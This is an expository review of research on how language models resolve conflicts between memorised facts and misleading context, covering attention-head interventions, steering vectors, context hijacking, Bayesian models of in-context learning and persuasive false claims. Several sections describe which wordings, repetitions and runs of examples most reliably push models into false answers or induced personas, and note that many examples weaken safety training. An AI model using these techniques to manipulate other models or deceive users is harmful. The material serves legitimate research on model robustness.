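Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, challenged the division of attention heads into "memory heads" and "context heads". They removed heads one at a time from Google's small Gemma model, placing either a single false sentence or a coherent paragraph arguing for the falsehood before the question. Removing one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the text's answer by 0.13 after the single sentence, which would suggest a memory head, but lowered it by 0.17 after the paragraph, which would suggest a context head. Of the four heads that most favoured memory after the single sentence, two favoured the text after the paragraph.

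A small theoretical model shows how one head could come to do both. Li and colleagues analyse a two-layer network that has to learn two tasks: recalling a fact about a subject, and repeating whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a word. A single head in the second layer can learn both through ordinary training. Let a be the strength with which it attends to the word it could copy, and b the strength with which it then promotes that word. Let a′ and b′ be the corresponding strengths for the subject and the stored fact. Given a prompt that calls on both tasks at once, the network gives the stored answer when

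e^a′ · b′ > e^a · b

and otherwise copies. The exponentials come from the attention formula, and they make small differences in attention count for a lot. If b and b′ are equal, a lead of 1 in attention strength gives a 2.7-fold advantage. More training on a fact should strengthen its side of the inequality. That fits an observation by Yu and colleagues, whose models held on to the capitals of frequently mentioned countries more often than those of obscure ones.

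Mixed heads are hard to intervene on because changing an early head alters the input to later ones. After the false paragraph, Gemma gave the right answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14, although removing each one alone had helped.

Li and colleagues' solution, JuICE (for "Just Run Twice"), uses a handful of examples to select heads that help the desired answer, or at least do not hurt it, under every condition. It first runs the model unmodified and records those heads' outputs. On a second run, it adds copies of the recorded outputs, scaled by positive or negative factors, to the same heads. Because the copies come from the first run, earlier corrections do not distort them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Gemma, averaged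 over six kinds of fact.

| | No false text | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Instruction to answer from memory | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| Same idea in a single run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

Li and colleagues chose the heads using only capital cities, and the method still worked for authors, athletes and company founders. In LLaMA-2-7B it raised accuracy after the false paragraph from 0.2 to 83.0 percent, slightly above the model's score with no false text. This is strong evidence that the facts were still available in the model while it was giving the wrong answer almost every time.

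JuICE can also make a model rely more on the text. On tasks where the text was right, this raised Gemma's average score from 45.0 to 66.2 percent. But someone has to choose the direction beforehand, and the method cannot distinguish an accurate update from a false paragraph. Setting it to favour memory would make a model ignore text naming a company's new chief executive as well as the Hitchcock sentence. A later section covers methods that change the balance between memory and text through training or the way a model's output words are selected.

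### Why copying is easier to induce than recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, left individual heads alone and changed the running total directly. They first collected 7,642 pairs of short texts covering 27 kinds of fact. In each pair, one text made a false but relevant claim, for example that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, lies in the Americas. The other mentioned the Americas in an unrelated sentence about heirloom seeds. For a given layer, they averaged the running totals at the false word over each set of texts and took the difference:

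v = mean(irrelevant texts) − mean(relevant texts)

They call v the arbitration vector. Adding α·v to the running total at that word, with a positive α, makes the rest of the network process a relevant claim more like an irrelevant mention. A negative α does the opposite. This is a form of activation steering, which the next section also discusses in connection with repeated examples.

Applying the vector in an early layer with α = 30 restored many stored answers that an authoritative-sounding falsehood had displaced. On one set of questions, Gemma2-2B went from almost no right answers to 66 percent, while OLMo-2, which has half as many weights, reached only 25 percent. The best layer was the sixth in Gemma2-2B and even earlier in some of the other tests. Setting α = −3 was enough to make models copy a word they would otherwise have ignored, and the best layers for this were generally deeper,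 such as the twelfth in Gemma2-2B.

Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. Inducing copying took a steering vector about a tenth as strong, barely affected fluency, and worked whether they added the vector at the subject, the false word or the last token. Restoring recall made the output noticeably less fluent and worked only at the false word, where the vector disrupted later heads' attention to that word and attention to the subject rose instead. By the last token, the network had already incorporated the false word, and steering there reduced copying without restoring the fact.

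The earlier experiments help explain the difference. A word to be copied is already in the prompt, so the network only has to attend to it. Restoring recall requires stopping copying that is already under way, and the stored fact must then be strong enough to determine the output. GPT-2 often produced neither answer once copying was suppressed, so the stored fact often wasn't strong enough.

The size of the difference is less certain. Farahani and colleagues tried only strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100, so "a tenth" is a rough figure. More importantly, they gave the models a standing instruction to copy an answer from the text whenever it contained one, which could make copying easy to induce and hard to suppress. The success rates for induced copying don't settle this, because a figure caption gives 34 percent as the peak in Gemma2-2B, while the main text gives it as the rate of recall before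 steering.

### Context hijacking

A model can give a wrong answer that the text mentions only to deny. GPT-2 correctly completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but if the prompt first states that the Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago, it answers "Chicago". In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) call this context hijacking, because the answer is changed by a true sentence that would not mislead a human reader.

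They tested it on a collection of 21,919 facts by adding up to five copies of a sentence such as "Do not think of Guam" before the prompt. The share of prompts for which the false answer was more probable than the true one rose sharply with the first copy and further with more. This measure counts a case as hijacked even if the model would have given a third answer, so it probably overstates how many answers changed. Hijacking LLaMA-2-7B required a more elaborate prompt than hijacking GPT-2, and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma was somewhat sensitive to the word "not".

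Copying heads could explain the answer "Chicago", since the word occurs in the text in a sentence much like the one to complete. But Jiang and colleagues found that related words alone could change a model's answer. Mentioning France, for instance, could push a model towards the false answer "French". They therefore propose that a language model works partly like an associative memory, treating each word of the context as a clue and retrieving what the clues jointly suggest.

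They made this precise with an artificial language. Each word is a string of m binary digits that stand for hidden features, such as being French or being a capital. Given an answer, the context consists mostly of words that differ from it in few digits, and the task is to work back from context to answer. A network with a single layer can do this. In the simplest version, attention averages the context words evenly, and a stored matrix then gives each possible answer t the score

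score(t) = (number of context words one digit away from t) / L

where L is the length of the context. Take m = 3 and the context 001, 010, 100. All three words are one digit away from 000, which scores 3/3 and wins. Now add 011, 101 and 110, which are all one digit away from 111. The two answers tie at 3/6. Repeat 110 once more and 111 wins by 4/7 to 3/7, although every clue to the original answer is still there.

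This score does not depend on word order, so a "not" cannot reverse the meaning of its neighbours. The account explains why related words and repetition mislead a model. It explains the Chicago example less well, because the artificial language leaves the answer out of the clues, whereas GPT-2's prompt contained the word it produced. Jiang and colleagues say the theory only partly explains hijacking. In a real model, both processes probably contribute.

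Larger models are much less likely to favor a false answer that the text denies. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested seven Pythia models on the capital-city prompts, comparing "is London" with "is not London". The smallest model, with 160 million weights, ranked the false city above the true one on 96 percent of prompts after the assertion and 97 percent after the denial. For the largest, with 12 billion, the figures were 51 and 9 percent. Putting about 128 tokens of unrelated prose between the denial and the question raised the 9 percent to 26, so the largest model's handling of "not" was still fragile.

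Experiments with forbidden words show a similar pattern. In *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), Mann, Saxena and colleagues told nine open models not to mention a given word. In most of them, the word was more probable soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of further text, but in GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest, this rebound was minimal or reversed. Part of the rebound may reflect how recently the prompt had named the word. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), the instruction eliminated forbidden words from the output, compared with a rate of 48.3 percent when the prompt mentioned them directly. The texts were still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden idea than texts written without any mention of it.

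*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a harder case, in which someone asks for the capital of France and forbids the word "Paris". The forbidden word is then both the answer the model has stored and a word in the text. The models gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "do not" in 90 percent of the cases where they used the word anyway, but also in 93 percent of the cases where they avoided it, so this difference in attention did not distinguish failures from successes. The feed-forward blocks did differ, pushing the output more strongly towards the forbidden word when the model failed.

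These results suggest that hijacking by a simple denial is mainly a weakness of small and older models. The newest commercial systems very probably answer "Paris" to the Chicago prompt, though that is an extrapolation from open models with at most 20 billion weights. After the obvious errors have gone, a word's presence in the prompt still seems to bias the model toward that word, though less strongly.

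### From small models to large ones

This weaker pull is called contextual entrainment. A token that has appeared in the prompt becomes more probable later, whether or not it is relevant. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a statement about where Japan is affected the scores of answers to a question about where Greece is, and "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia". *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found the same tendency for whole sentences, including false ones, in 26 models. The effect was weaker in larger models, and 2 to 4 percent of the attention heads controlled it.

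The head that Yu and colleagues found for capitals did not transfer to other facts, so each kind of fact might need its own repair. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with prompts that state the capital of Japan and then ask for that of China. When the first sentence hurt performance, it reduced the right answer's lead over the distracting one by 3.86 points on average, which cuts the odds by a factor of about 47. They searched for the 80 heads whose removal best undid this damage, first for each of 19 kinds of relation and then for all of them together. The heads from the combined search worked slightly better on average than those from the separate searches. Many heads recurred, and those found in only a few searches had almost no effect. Heads chosen for one relation still worked best on that relation, so the copying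 mechanism is partly shared and partly specialised.

Fouilhé and colleagues ran the broadest check on the early findings, testing 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights. In every family, the text's answer and the stored answer separated decisively only in the second half of the network, as they had in GPT-2. Larger models tended to rely more on stored facts, though this varied a good deal between families. Other findings were less consistent across models. The advantage of frequently mentioned countries appeared clearly in 17 of the 31 models and vanished in the two largest Qwen3 models. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant increased reliance on memory by 20.9 percentage points in one version of Ministral and reduced it by 12.7 points in Qwen3.

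The wording of the question mattered more than any of this. After the same false sentence, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0 percent of the time when the prompt posed a formal question, and 95 percent of the time when it continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Results from one prompt format therefore can't establish whether a model generally answers from memory or from the text. The exact percentages in the attention-head experiments are also hard to generalise, since most come from one or two formats.

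There is little direct evidence about the largest commercial models, because outsiders cannot inspect or alter their heads without the weights. If these models use the same basic architecture, their answers also come from a sum of many contributions, and some form of the contest between stored fact and text should occur in them. Which heads matter and how strongly they need adjusting will differ, as they already do between GPT-2 and Pythia. Many newer models also write out long reasoning before they answer. Fouilhé and colleagues included some reasoning models but allowed them only ten tokens, too few to reason in. With more tokens, such a model could write "Warsaw" in its reasoning, which would give the copying heads the right answer to copy as well as the wrong one.

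## How repeated examples accumulate and flip behaviour

A false sentence about Poland's capital mainly affects a model's answers about Poland, but a series of examples can change its answers to questions that the examples never mention. Suppose someone gives a model thirty film reviews, with every favourable review labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive", and then asks it to label a new review that calls a film wonderful. The examples contain no information about that film, but they show how the labels work in this context, and a model that follows them will answer "negative".

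One swapped label could be a typing mistake, but thirty make sense only if the writer is using each label to mean the other. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning resembles this kind of reasoning. A model is trained on many kinds of text, and the examples in its context are evidence about which kind it is continuing. Likewise, if a character in a transcript has answered twenty questions rudely, the most probable continuation is another rude answer.

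### From Bayes' rule to a tipping point

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write c for the demonstrated behaviour, c′ for the model's usual behaviour and x for the examples. Then

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, the odds before any examples. The second measures how much better the examples fit c than c′. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each independent example adds its own amount to the log-odds. If a swapped label is four times as probable under c as under c′, every such label adds log 4, or about 1.4.

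Real models gain less from each further example. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow for this with the formula

log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour = b + g × N^(1−a)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the prior (negative if the behaviour is unusual for the model), g is the strength of each example, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the returns diminish. The exponent comes from earlier measurements, in which models' prediction error fell as a power of the number of examples. If the nth example adds A/n^a to the log-odds, then N examples add about A/(1−a) × N^(1−a), so g = A/(1−a). An ideal Bayesian reasoner with independent examples would have a = 0, so the diminishing returns are a fit to how models behave and do not follow from Bayes' rule.

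To turn log-odds L into a probability, compute 1/(1 + e^(−L)). The demonstrated behaviour becomes more probable than the usual one when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = (−b/g)^(1/(1−a))

The change can look sudden. With the invented values b = −6, g = 1 and a = 0.5, the log-odds are −6 plus the square root of N. At 16 examples they are −2, and the model shows the new behaviour with probability 0.12. The probability is 0.50 at 36 examples, the tipping point, and 0.88 at 64. Someone who saw the behaviour about one time in eight with 16 examples would hardly expect it nearly nine times in ten with 64. Yet no single example had a large effect. The first added 1 to the log-odds and the thirty-sixth added 0.08.

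The tipping point depends strongly on the prior. With b = −3 instead of −6, it falls from 36 examples to 9. Halving the initial resistance cuts the number of examples needed to a quarter because each additional example has less effect than the one before.

### Personas and rotated labels

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on five questionnaires about personality and outlook, on topics such as narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each had 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The demonstrations were questions answered as someone with that trait or belief would answer them, and the model then answered a new one. The matching answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model could not succeed by always giving the same answer.

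The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Prompts contained up to 128 examples, and each setting used 100 random selections of examples. The average probability of a matching answer rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off close to 1. A separate task used sentences about finance with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" rotated, so that each word had another's meaning. The curve for this task had the same shape, but Llama-3.1-8B needed many more examples.

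They combined the examples with activation steering, as in the experiments on copying and recall. The vector they added was the average internal state after answers that fit the trait, minus the average after answers that did not. The formula gains one term:

log-odds = b + k × m + g × N^(1−a)

where m is the strength of the steering and k is its effect per unit. Steering adds the same amount however many examples the context holds, so Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change of prior. In the invented example, steering that adds 3 to the log-odds moves the tipping point from 36 examples to 9, and steering that subtracts 3 moves it to 81. The measured curves shifted left and right in this way.

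For each model and questionnaire, they fitted four numbers (b, k, g and a) to 725 averages. To check the fit, they repeatedly left out a few neighbouring steering strengths and predicted the results at those strengths. The average correlation between the predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen, 0.97 for Gemma and 0.96 for the rotated labels. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the models already showed to some extent, such as an interest in science.

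These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that both climb from near 0 to near 1 at about the same place will correlate strongly. Every number of examples tested was also used in the fitting, so the test shows that the formula works for a new steering strength, but not that someone could measure a model's behaviour after ten examples and forecast it after a hundred. The formula also describes averages over many selections of examples, so individual prompts may vary a good deal from its predictions.

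Steering behaves like a change of prior only within limits. When the vector was too strong, the answers drifted towards fifty-fifty, whatever the examples showed. Steering worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in one further model, Phi-4-mini.

Llama-3.1-70B, which has almost nine times as many weights as the main model, followed the same formula with a correlation of 0.98. Its greater size gave no protection, since it took up the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) reported in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* that long runs of examples have also weakened models' safety training.

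### Inference or copying

Plain copying can also produce an S-shaped curve, so such a curve does not prove that a model is weighing hypotheses. In the simplified network used to explain errors with old values, the chance of copying an answer equals its share of attention. If each of N examples adds one unit of attention to the demonstrated answer, and the usual answer receives w units, the log-odds of copying the demonstrated answer are log N − log w. The probability of copying it therefore follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against log N.

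Arora and colleagues compared four formulas on small networks trained on artificial sequences. One was Bayesian, but without the diminishing return. Another was a logistic curve in which the log-odds rise with the logarithm of N, as they do in the copying calculation. When fitted to all the data, the two were almost equally accurate, with typical errors of 2.8 percent of the average value for the Bayesian formula and 2.7 percent for the logistic one. The Bayesian formula was better at forecasting: given only the first 5 percent of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 4.9 percent, against 8.1 percent for the logistic formula. The better forecasts are some evidence for the Bayesian account, though they come from toy networks. The close fit to the full data doesn't support it over the logistic formula, which fit about as well.

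Coin flips allow a more direct test, since we can calculate what a Bayesian should expect. Imaginary counts of heads and tails express the prior, and each flip adds one to the matching count. Someone who starts with 7 heads and 3 tails expects heads 70 percent of the time. After ten tails in a row, they expect heads 35 percent of the time (7/20).

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, listed flips of a biased coin in the prompt and measured the probability that small open models gave to heads on the next flip. All the models started out biased towards heads. Telling them the coin's true bias hardly helped the versions without assistant training, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 percent. Showing them flips worked much better. Three flips brought the estimates noticeably closer to the truth, although a hundred still left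 some error.

In another run, the coin's bias changed halfway, from 75 percent heads over the first 50 flips to 25 percent over the next 50. A reasoner that counts every flip equally would end up near 50 percent. The models gave more weight to recent flips, and Gupta and colleagues could match this behaviour by multiplying the running counts of heads and tails by a discount d before adding each new result. The best value of d ranged from 0.31 for the assistant version of Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the assistant version of Mistral-7B.

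They describe the discount as slight, which is fair for only some of the models. With a discount of d, all past flips together can never weigh more than 1/(1 − d) new ones, which is about eleven flips for Mistral and one and a half for Gemma. In four of the eight models the total was below two, and a program that mostly repeated the latest result would have given much the same estimates. One of those four was the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B, with d = 0.47, yet the same model needed a long run of examples before it accepted rotated labels. How quickly old examples lose their weight evidently depends on the task, and the formula of Bigelow and colleagues counts examples but ignores their order.

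Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (*Belief or Circuitry?*, 2026) examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B during a task that either copying or inference could solve. They placed 16 unrelated nouns on a four-by-four grid or around a ring. The prompt was a random walk through this layout, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. The model had to continue with another valid neighbour. A copying head can do this by repeating what followed the current word earlier in the prompt. A model that has worked out the layout can also name neighbours that have not appeared together in the prompt.

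When the prompt mixed equal stretches from a grid and a ring, the researchers could recover both layouts from the network's internal states, in separate directions. They argue that pure copying would have blended the two. They also inserted the internal state at the last word of a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended with the same word. Doing this in the late layers transferred the preference for the grid almost completely and raised the scores of neighbours that had never followed that word in the ring prompt. They conclude that copying and inference operate side by side.

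That may well be right, but these experiments don't rule out copying alone as the explanation. The neighbours missing from the ring prompt could have appeared in the grid prompt, in which case the transplanted state may have carried an answer that copying heads had already retrieved. The model also needed more context to learn the grid than the ring, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues attribute to the grid's greater complexity. Copying could have the same effect, because a walk around a ring keeps returning to the same few words and so provides steps to copy sooner. One of their scores, which should fall as neighbouring words move closer together inside the network, instead rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the context grew.

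The questionnaire results are harder to explain by copying, since repeating a recent "Yes" would match the trait only half the time. An attention head could still copy the answer from the most similar earlier statement. The Bayesian formula is useful for predicting a model's behaviour whether or not the model is copying, and Gupta and colleagues state that they do not claim the models are Bayesian internally.

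### Correct examples that teach the wrong rule

Researchers first studied misleading demonstrations by changing the labels. As Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Min and colleagues argued in 2022 that demonstrations do more than show which answer belongs to which input. In 2023, Wei and colleagues altered the labels and found that larger models could learn a new mapping from the context. This fits how quickly Llama-3.1-70B took up a persona. Other early experiments altered the input text instead. Some changed a demonstration's meaning but kept its old label, which made the demonstration false. When accuracy fell, researchers couldn't tell whether the false demonstration or the unusual text had caused the drop.

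Qiu and colleagues separated the two by keeping every demonstration true. They edited sentences from film reviews to reverse the sentiment, then corrected the labels to match. One edited sentence reads "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", with the label "negative". The prompt contained 32 demonstrations and an instruction to do sentiment analysis, and the test sentences were ordinary. As a control, they replaced the text of the demonstrations with neutral facts, such as the sun rising in the east. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Results for prompts with demonstrations are averages over 100 runs.

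| | No demonstrations | Ordinary | All edited | All neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

Guessing between two labels would score about 50 percent, so Llama-2-7B had lost nearly all of an ability it showed without examples. The neutral facts lowered its score much less, although they contained no information about sentiment.

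A model that fails to account for the word "can't" probably treats the edited sentences as examples with swapped labels. After repeated examples that pair "wonderful" with the label "negative", it applies the same rule to a favourable sentence. Qiu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Most of the decline came once a large share of the demonstrations had been edited, as in a process with a tipping point. Llama-2-7B still scored 95.0 percent with half the demonstrations edited and 80.3 percent with three quarters edited.

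Tests on edited sentences further supported the explanation. Llama-2-7B labelled 93.6 percent of these correctly without demonstrations. Its accuracy fell to 48.0 percent with 32 ordinary demonstrations, all of them correct, but was 88.7 percent with 32 edited ones. Correct examples can therefore lower accuracy if they come from a different kind of text than the question. But the explanation does not cover every model. Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy on edited sentences fell from 39.2 to 15.8 percent when the demonstrations were edited too.

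Larger models were mostly less affected in this experiment, but in the persona test the larger model adopted the persona sooner. These results are compatible if size mainly helps a model find the rule that the examples really follow. That rule was to answer in character in the persona test and to label sentiment as usual in the film reviews, where the larger models could still recognise it despite the negations.

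The order of the demonstrations also mattered, but its effect differed between models. With 28 of the 32 edited, Llama-2-7B scored 72.9 percent when the edited ones were placed at random and 58.1 percent when they came last, next to the question. Edited demonstrations hurt Llama-3.1-8B more when they came early. With 24 edited, it scored 83.4 percent when they came first and 97.1 percent when they came last. The preference for recent evidence in the coin-flip experiment therefore does not always hold.

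Demonstrations with correct answers also did harm when Qiu and colleagues added clutter to them. On the harder of two sets of arithmetic word problems, putting irrelevant numbers into all 16 demonstrations reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 50.5 to 28.2 percent, while the 13B and 70B versions lost no accuracy. On difficult logic puzzles, extra facts and reordered premises lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about six percentage points and Gemma-4 31B's by little more than one. The most capable models they tested were nearly immune to all of this, and they are still much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

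### Answering the wrong question

A demonstration can also mislead a model without teaching it a wrong rule. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Ministral-3-8B maths competition problems. It solved 87.5 percent when told only to reason step by step. They then added worked solutions, chosen either at random or for being the most similar to the problem.

| Demonstrations | Average prompt length in tokens | Correct answers | Answers that wrongly matched a demonstration's |
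|---|---|---|---|
| Three random | 3,859 | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| One retrieved | 3,807 | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| Three retrieved | 11,112 | 26.5% | 64.3% |

Three retrieved demonstrations lowered the model's accuracy by 61 percentage points, even though retrieval is meant to make examples more useful. In almost nine in ten of its wrong answers, the model gave the answer to one of the demonstration problems, compared with just under half when there was only one retrieved demonstration.

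The retrieved solutions were long because they came from problems that the model had sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which tend to need more working. When Zhang and colleagues cut the prompt to its earlier length by keeping one demonstration instead of three, accuracy returned to about 68 percent, still 19 points below the score with no demonstrations. They take this as a sign that length caused much of the drop, but the change also removed two of the three answers that the model could mistake for its own, so either length or the number of competing answers could explain the recovery. They do not report whether all the retrieved solutions were correct, so faulty working could also account for some of the loss.

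Gemma-4-E4B, a model of similar size, gained from demonstrations on the same problems. Its score rose from 67.7 percent to 77.9 percent with three random demonstrations and to 74.1 percent with three retrieved ones. Much of that gain probably came from better formatting rather than better problem-solving. Gemma often failed to put its final answer in the required box, and when another model extracted the answers from its failed attempts, its score without demonstrations was about 91 percent.

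To study the effect of length separately, Zhang and colleagues rewrote test problems into close variants with the same method of solution, and used each variant as the demonstration for its original. One such demonstration improved accuracy substantially and a few repetitions improved it further, but with more repetitions accuracy fell, eventually below the level with no demonstrations. They conclude that length alone can lower accuracy. This is the best evidence for that view, because the repeated text was relevant and had passed a check for correctness. However, they had discarded variants whose final answer was identical to another's, so the repeated solution probably ended in a number that was wrong for the test problem, and each repetition gave the model another chance to copy it. The formula for accumulating examples cannot describe this rise and fall in accuracy, because its log-odds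 can only rise as N grows.

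## Repeating a false statement about a known fact

A false statement such as "Alfred Hitchcock directed 2001: A Space Odyssey" influences a model more directly than a set of demonstrations, because it supplies an answer to the question that follows. Studies differ widely on how often one such statement is enough to change the model's answer.

### One false sentence

In 2021 Shayne Longpre and colleagues took passages that contained the right answer to a question and replaced that answer with another name. In one example, the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter (reprinted in Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, 2024). Models kept their stored answers in up to 20 percent of cases on one collection of questions and up to 75 percent on another. In 2024 Jian Xie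 and colleagues had a language model write complete false passages, and the models they tested followed about 96 percent of them.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to the quality of the passages. A passage with one name swapped still describes Saint Peter in every other detail, which reveals the swap. The type of model probably mattered too, since Kortukov and colleagues cite a later study in which GPT-3 models kept their stored answers less often on passages altered in the same way. They also tested cases where the model's stored answer was wrong and a real document gave the right one. Models kept the wrong answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 percent of these cases.

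Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each false sentence named a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". The questions fell into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent.

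| | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer, little-known subjects | After the model's own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

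When the false sentence simply preceded the question, the subject's fame made little difference except in Llama, which gave the false answer for 94.7 percent of little-known subjects and 72.0 percent of well-known ones. Some of the claims Llama did not repeat were absurd, such as the claim that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

Fame mattered more when the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn and the user then replied that a new source disagreed and gave the false sentence. Each 2.7-fold increase in page views lowered the odds that the model followed the false sentence by 31 to 40 percent. DeepSeek's figures are low here partly because it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time.

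Page views also reflect whether a model had learned the fact at all. Without any added text, the five models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so many of the false answers did not replace a correct one. The analysis of page views did not adjust for this. A cleaner comparison is possible with another version of the test, in which the prompt restated the model's earlier answer ("You said...") and gave the falsehood in the same message. On questions it had answered correctly by itself, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.6 percent for Llama.

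The instruction had the largest effect. Every model followed the false sentence when told to rely only on the document. The last column of the table shows results for the same 100 questions with the opposite instruction, which also warned that the document might contain errors. With that instruction, the three closed commercial models mostly ignored the false sentence, while DeepSeek and Llama often still followed it. Most real questions come with neither instruction.

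### Wording the claim

People state falsehoods in many ways, and some wordings are more persuasive to a model than others. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, put false versions of 3,462 facts into 19 kinds of wording. After each one, they asked a model two questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. They counted the model as following the claim only if it rejected Paris and accepted London. They also asked both questions with no claim present, and dropped any fact the model did not get right both times. Their measure is therefore close to false adoption as defined earlier:

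context-following rate = claims followed / (claims followed + stored answers kept)

They ranked the wordings for each of 16 open models and averaged the ranks. Six came out significantly more persuasive than chance would predict:

- a tone for children ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London")
- a command to remember the claim
- formal language
- an appeal to an authority such as the World Factbook
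- an invitation to suppose that the claim is true
- an emotional appeal

The least persuasive phrasings included statements with "might be", reports of what someone else believes ("My brother believes..."), questions such as "Isn't London the capital of France?", and counterfactuals. Phrasings with "definitely" did not rank significantly above chance.

Much of this order is sensible. A brother's belief is weak evidence about France, and someone who says "suppose" probably wants an answer that accepts the supposition, so the high rank of that wording does not show gullibility. The high rank of authorities is more worrying, because anyone can attribute a false sentence to a reference work. Rankings don't show how much each wording changed the answers, though, so a consistent difference in rank could reflect only a small difference in effect.

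Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the false claims less often than smaller ones, while the Qwen3 assistants followed most of them at every size. Assistant training usually made models follow the claims less often, but the assistant version of Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1 percent more often than the raw version. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that this training could make a model either more or less likely to follow such claims.

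Style also matters in longer texts. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, gave models false passages of about 500 words in six styles. On questions about a single fact, passages written like an encyclopedia entry or a scientific reference misled models most. On questions that required combining facts, news reports and confident language misled them more. After one false passage, models kept the answer they had known in less than 20 percent of cases.

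### The same sentence up to ten times

Fastowski and Kasneci made an early measurement of the effect of repetition, using four models that have all since been superseded. They tested each model on the questions it had already answered correctly from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions. They placed a false sentence before each question once, twice, five or ten times, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the percentage of answers that were still correct.

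| | No false sentence | Once | Twice | 5 times | 10 times | 10 times, asked for the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 92.1 | 75.9 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 81.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.2 | 78.1 | 64.2 | 59.2 | 57.8 | 67.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 51.6 | 35.2 | 28.7 | 26.5 | 30.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 82.9 | 35.9 | 23.1 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 17.7 |

The first copy lowered scores the most in three of the models, but GPT-4o lost 6.6 points with the first copy and another 16.2 with the second, although the second added no information. Further copies had less and less effect, as with repeated demonstrations, and every model lost less than three points between five copies and ten.

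In the last column, the prompt asked for the "true and exact" answer instead of the "exact" one. This change recovered 12.3 points for GPT-4o and 9.3 for GPT-3.5, but only 3.6 for Mistral-7B and 1.9 for LLaMA-2-13B. Some of the larger models' errors therefore probably came from going along with the prompt. The smaller models may have been unable to follow the hint, or may not have stored the fact strongly enough to fall back on it.

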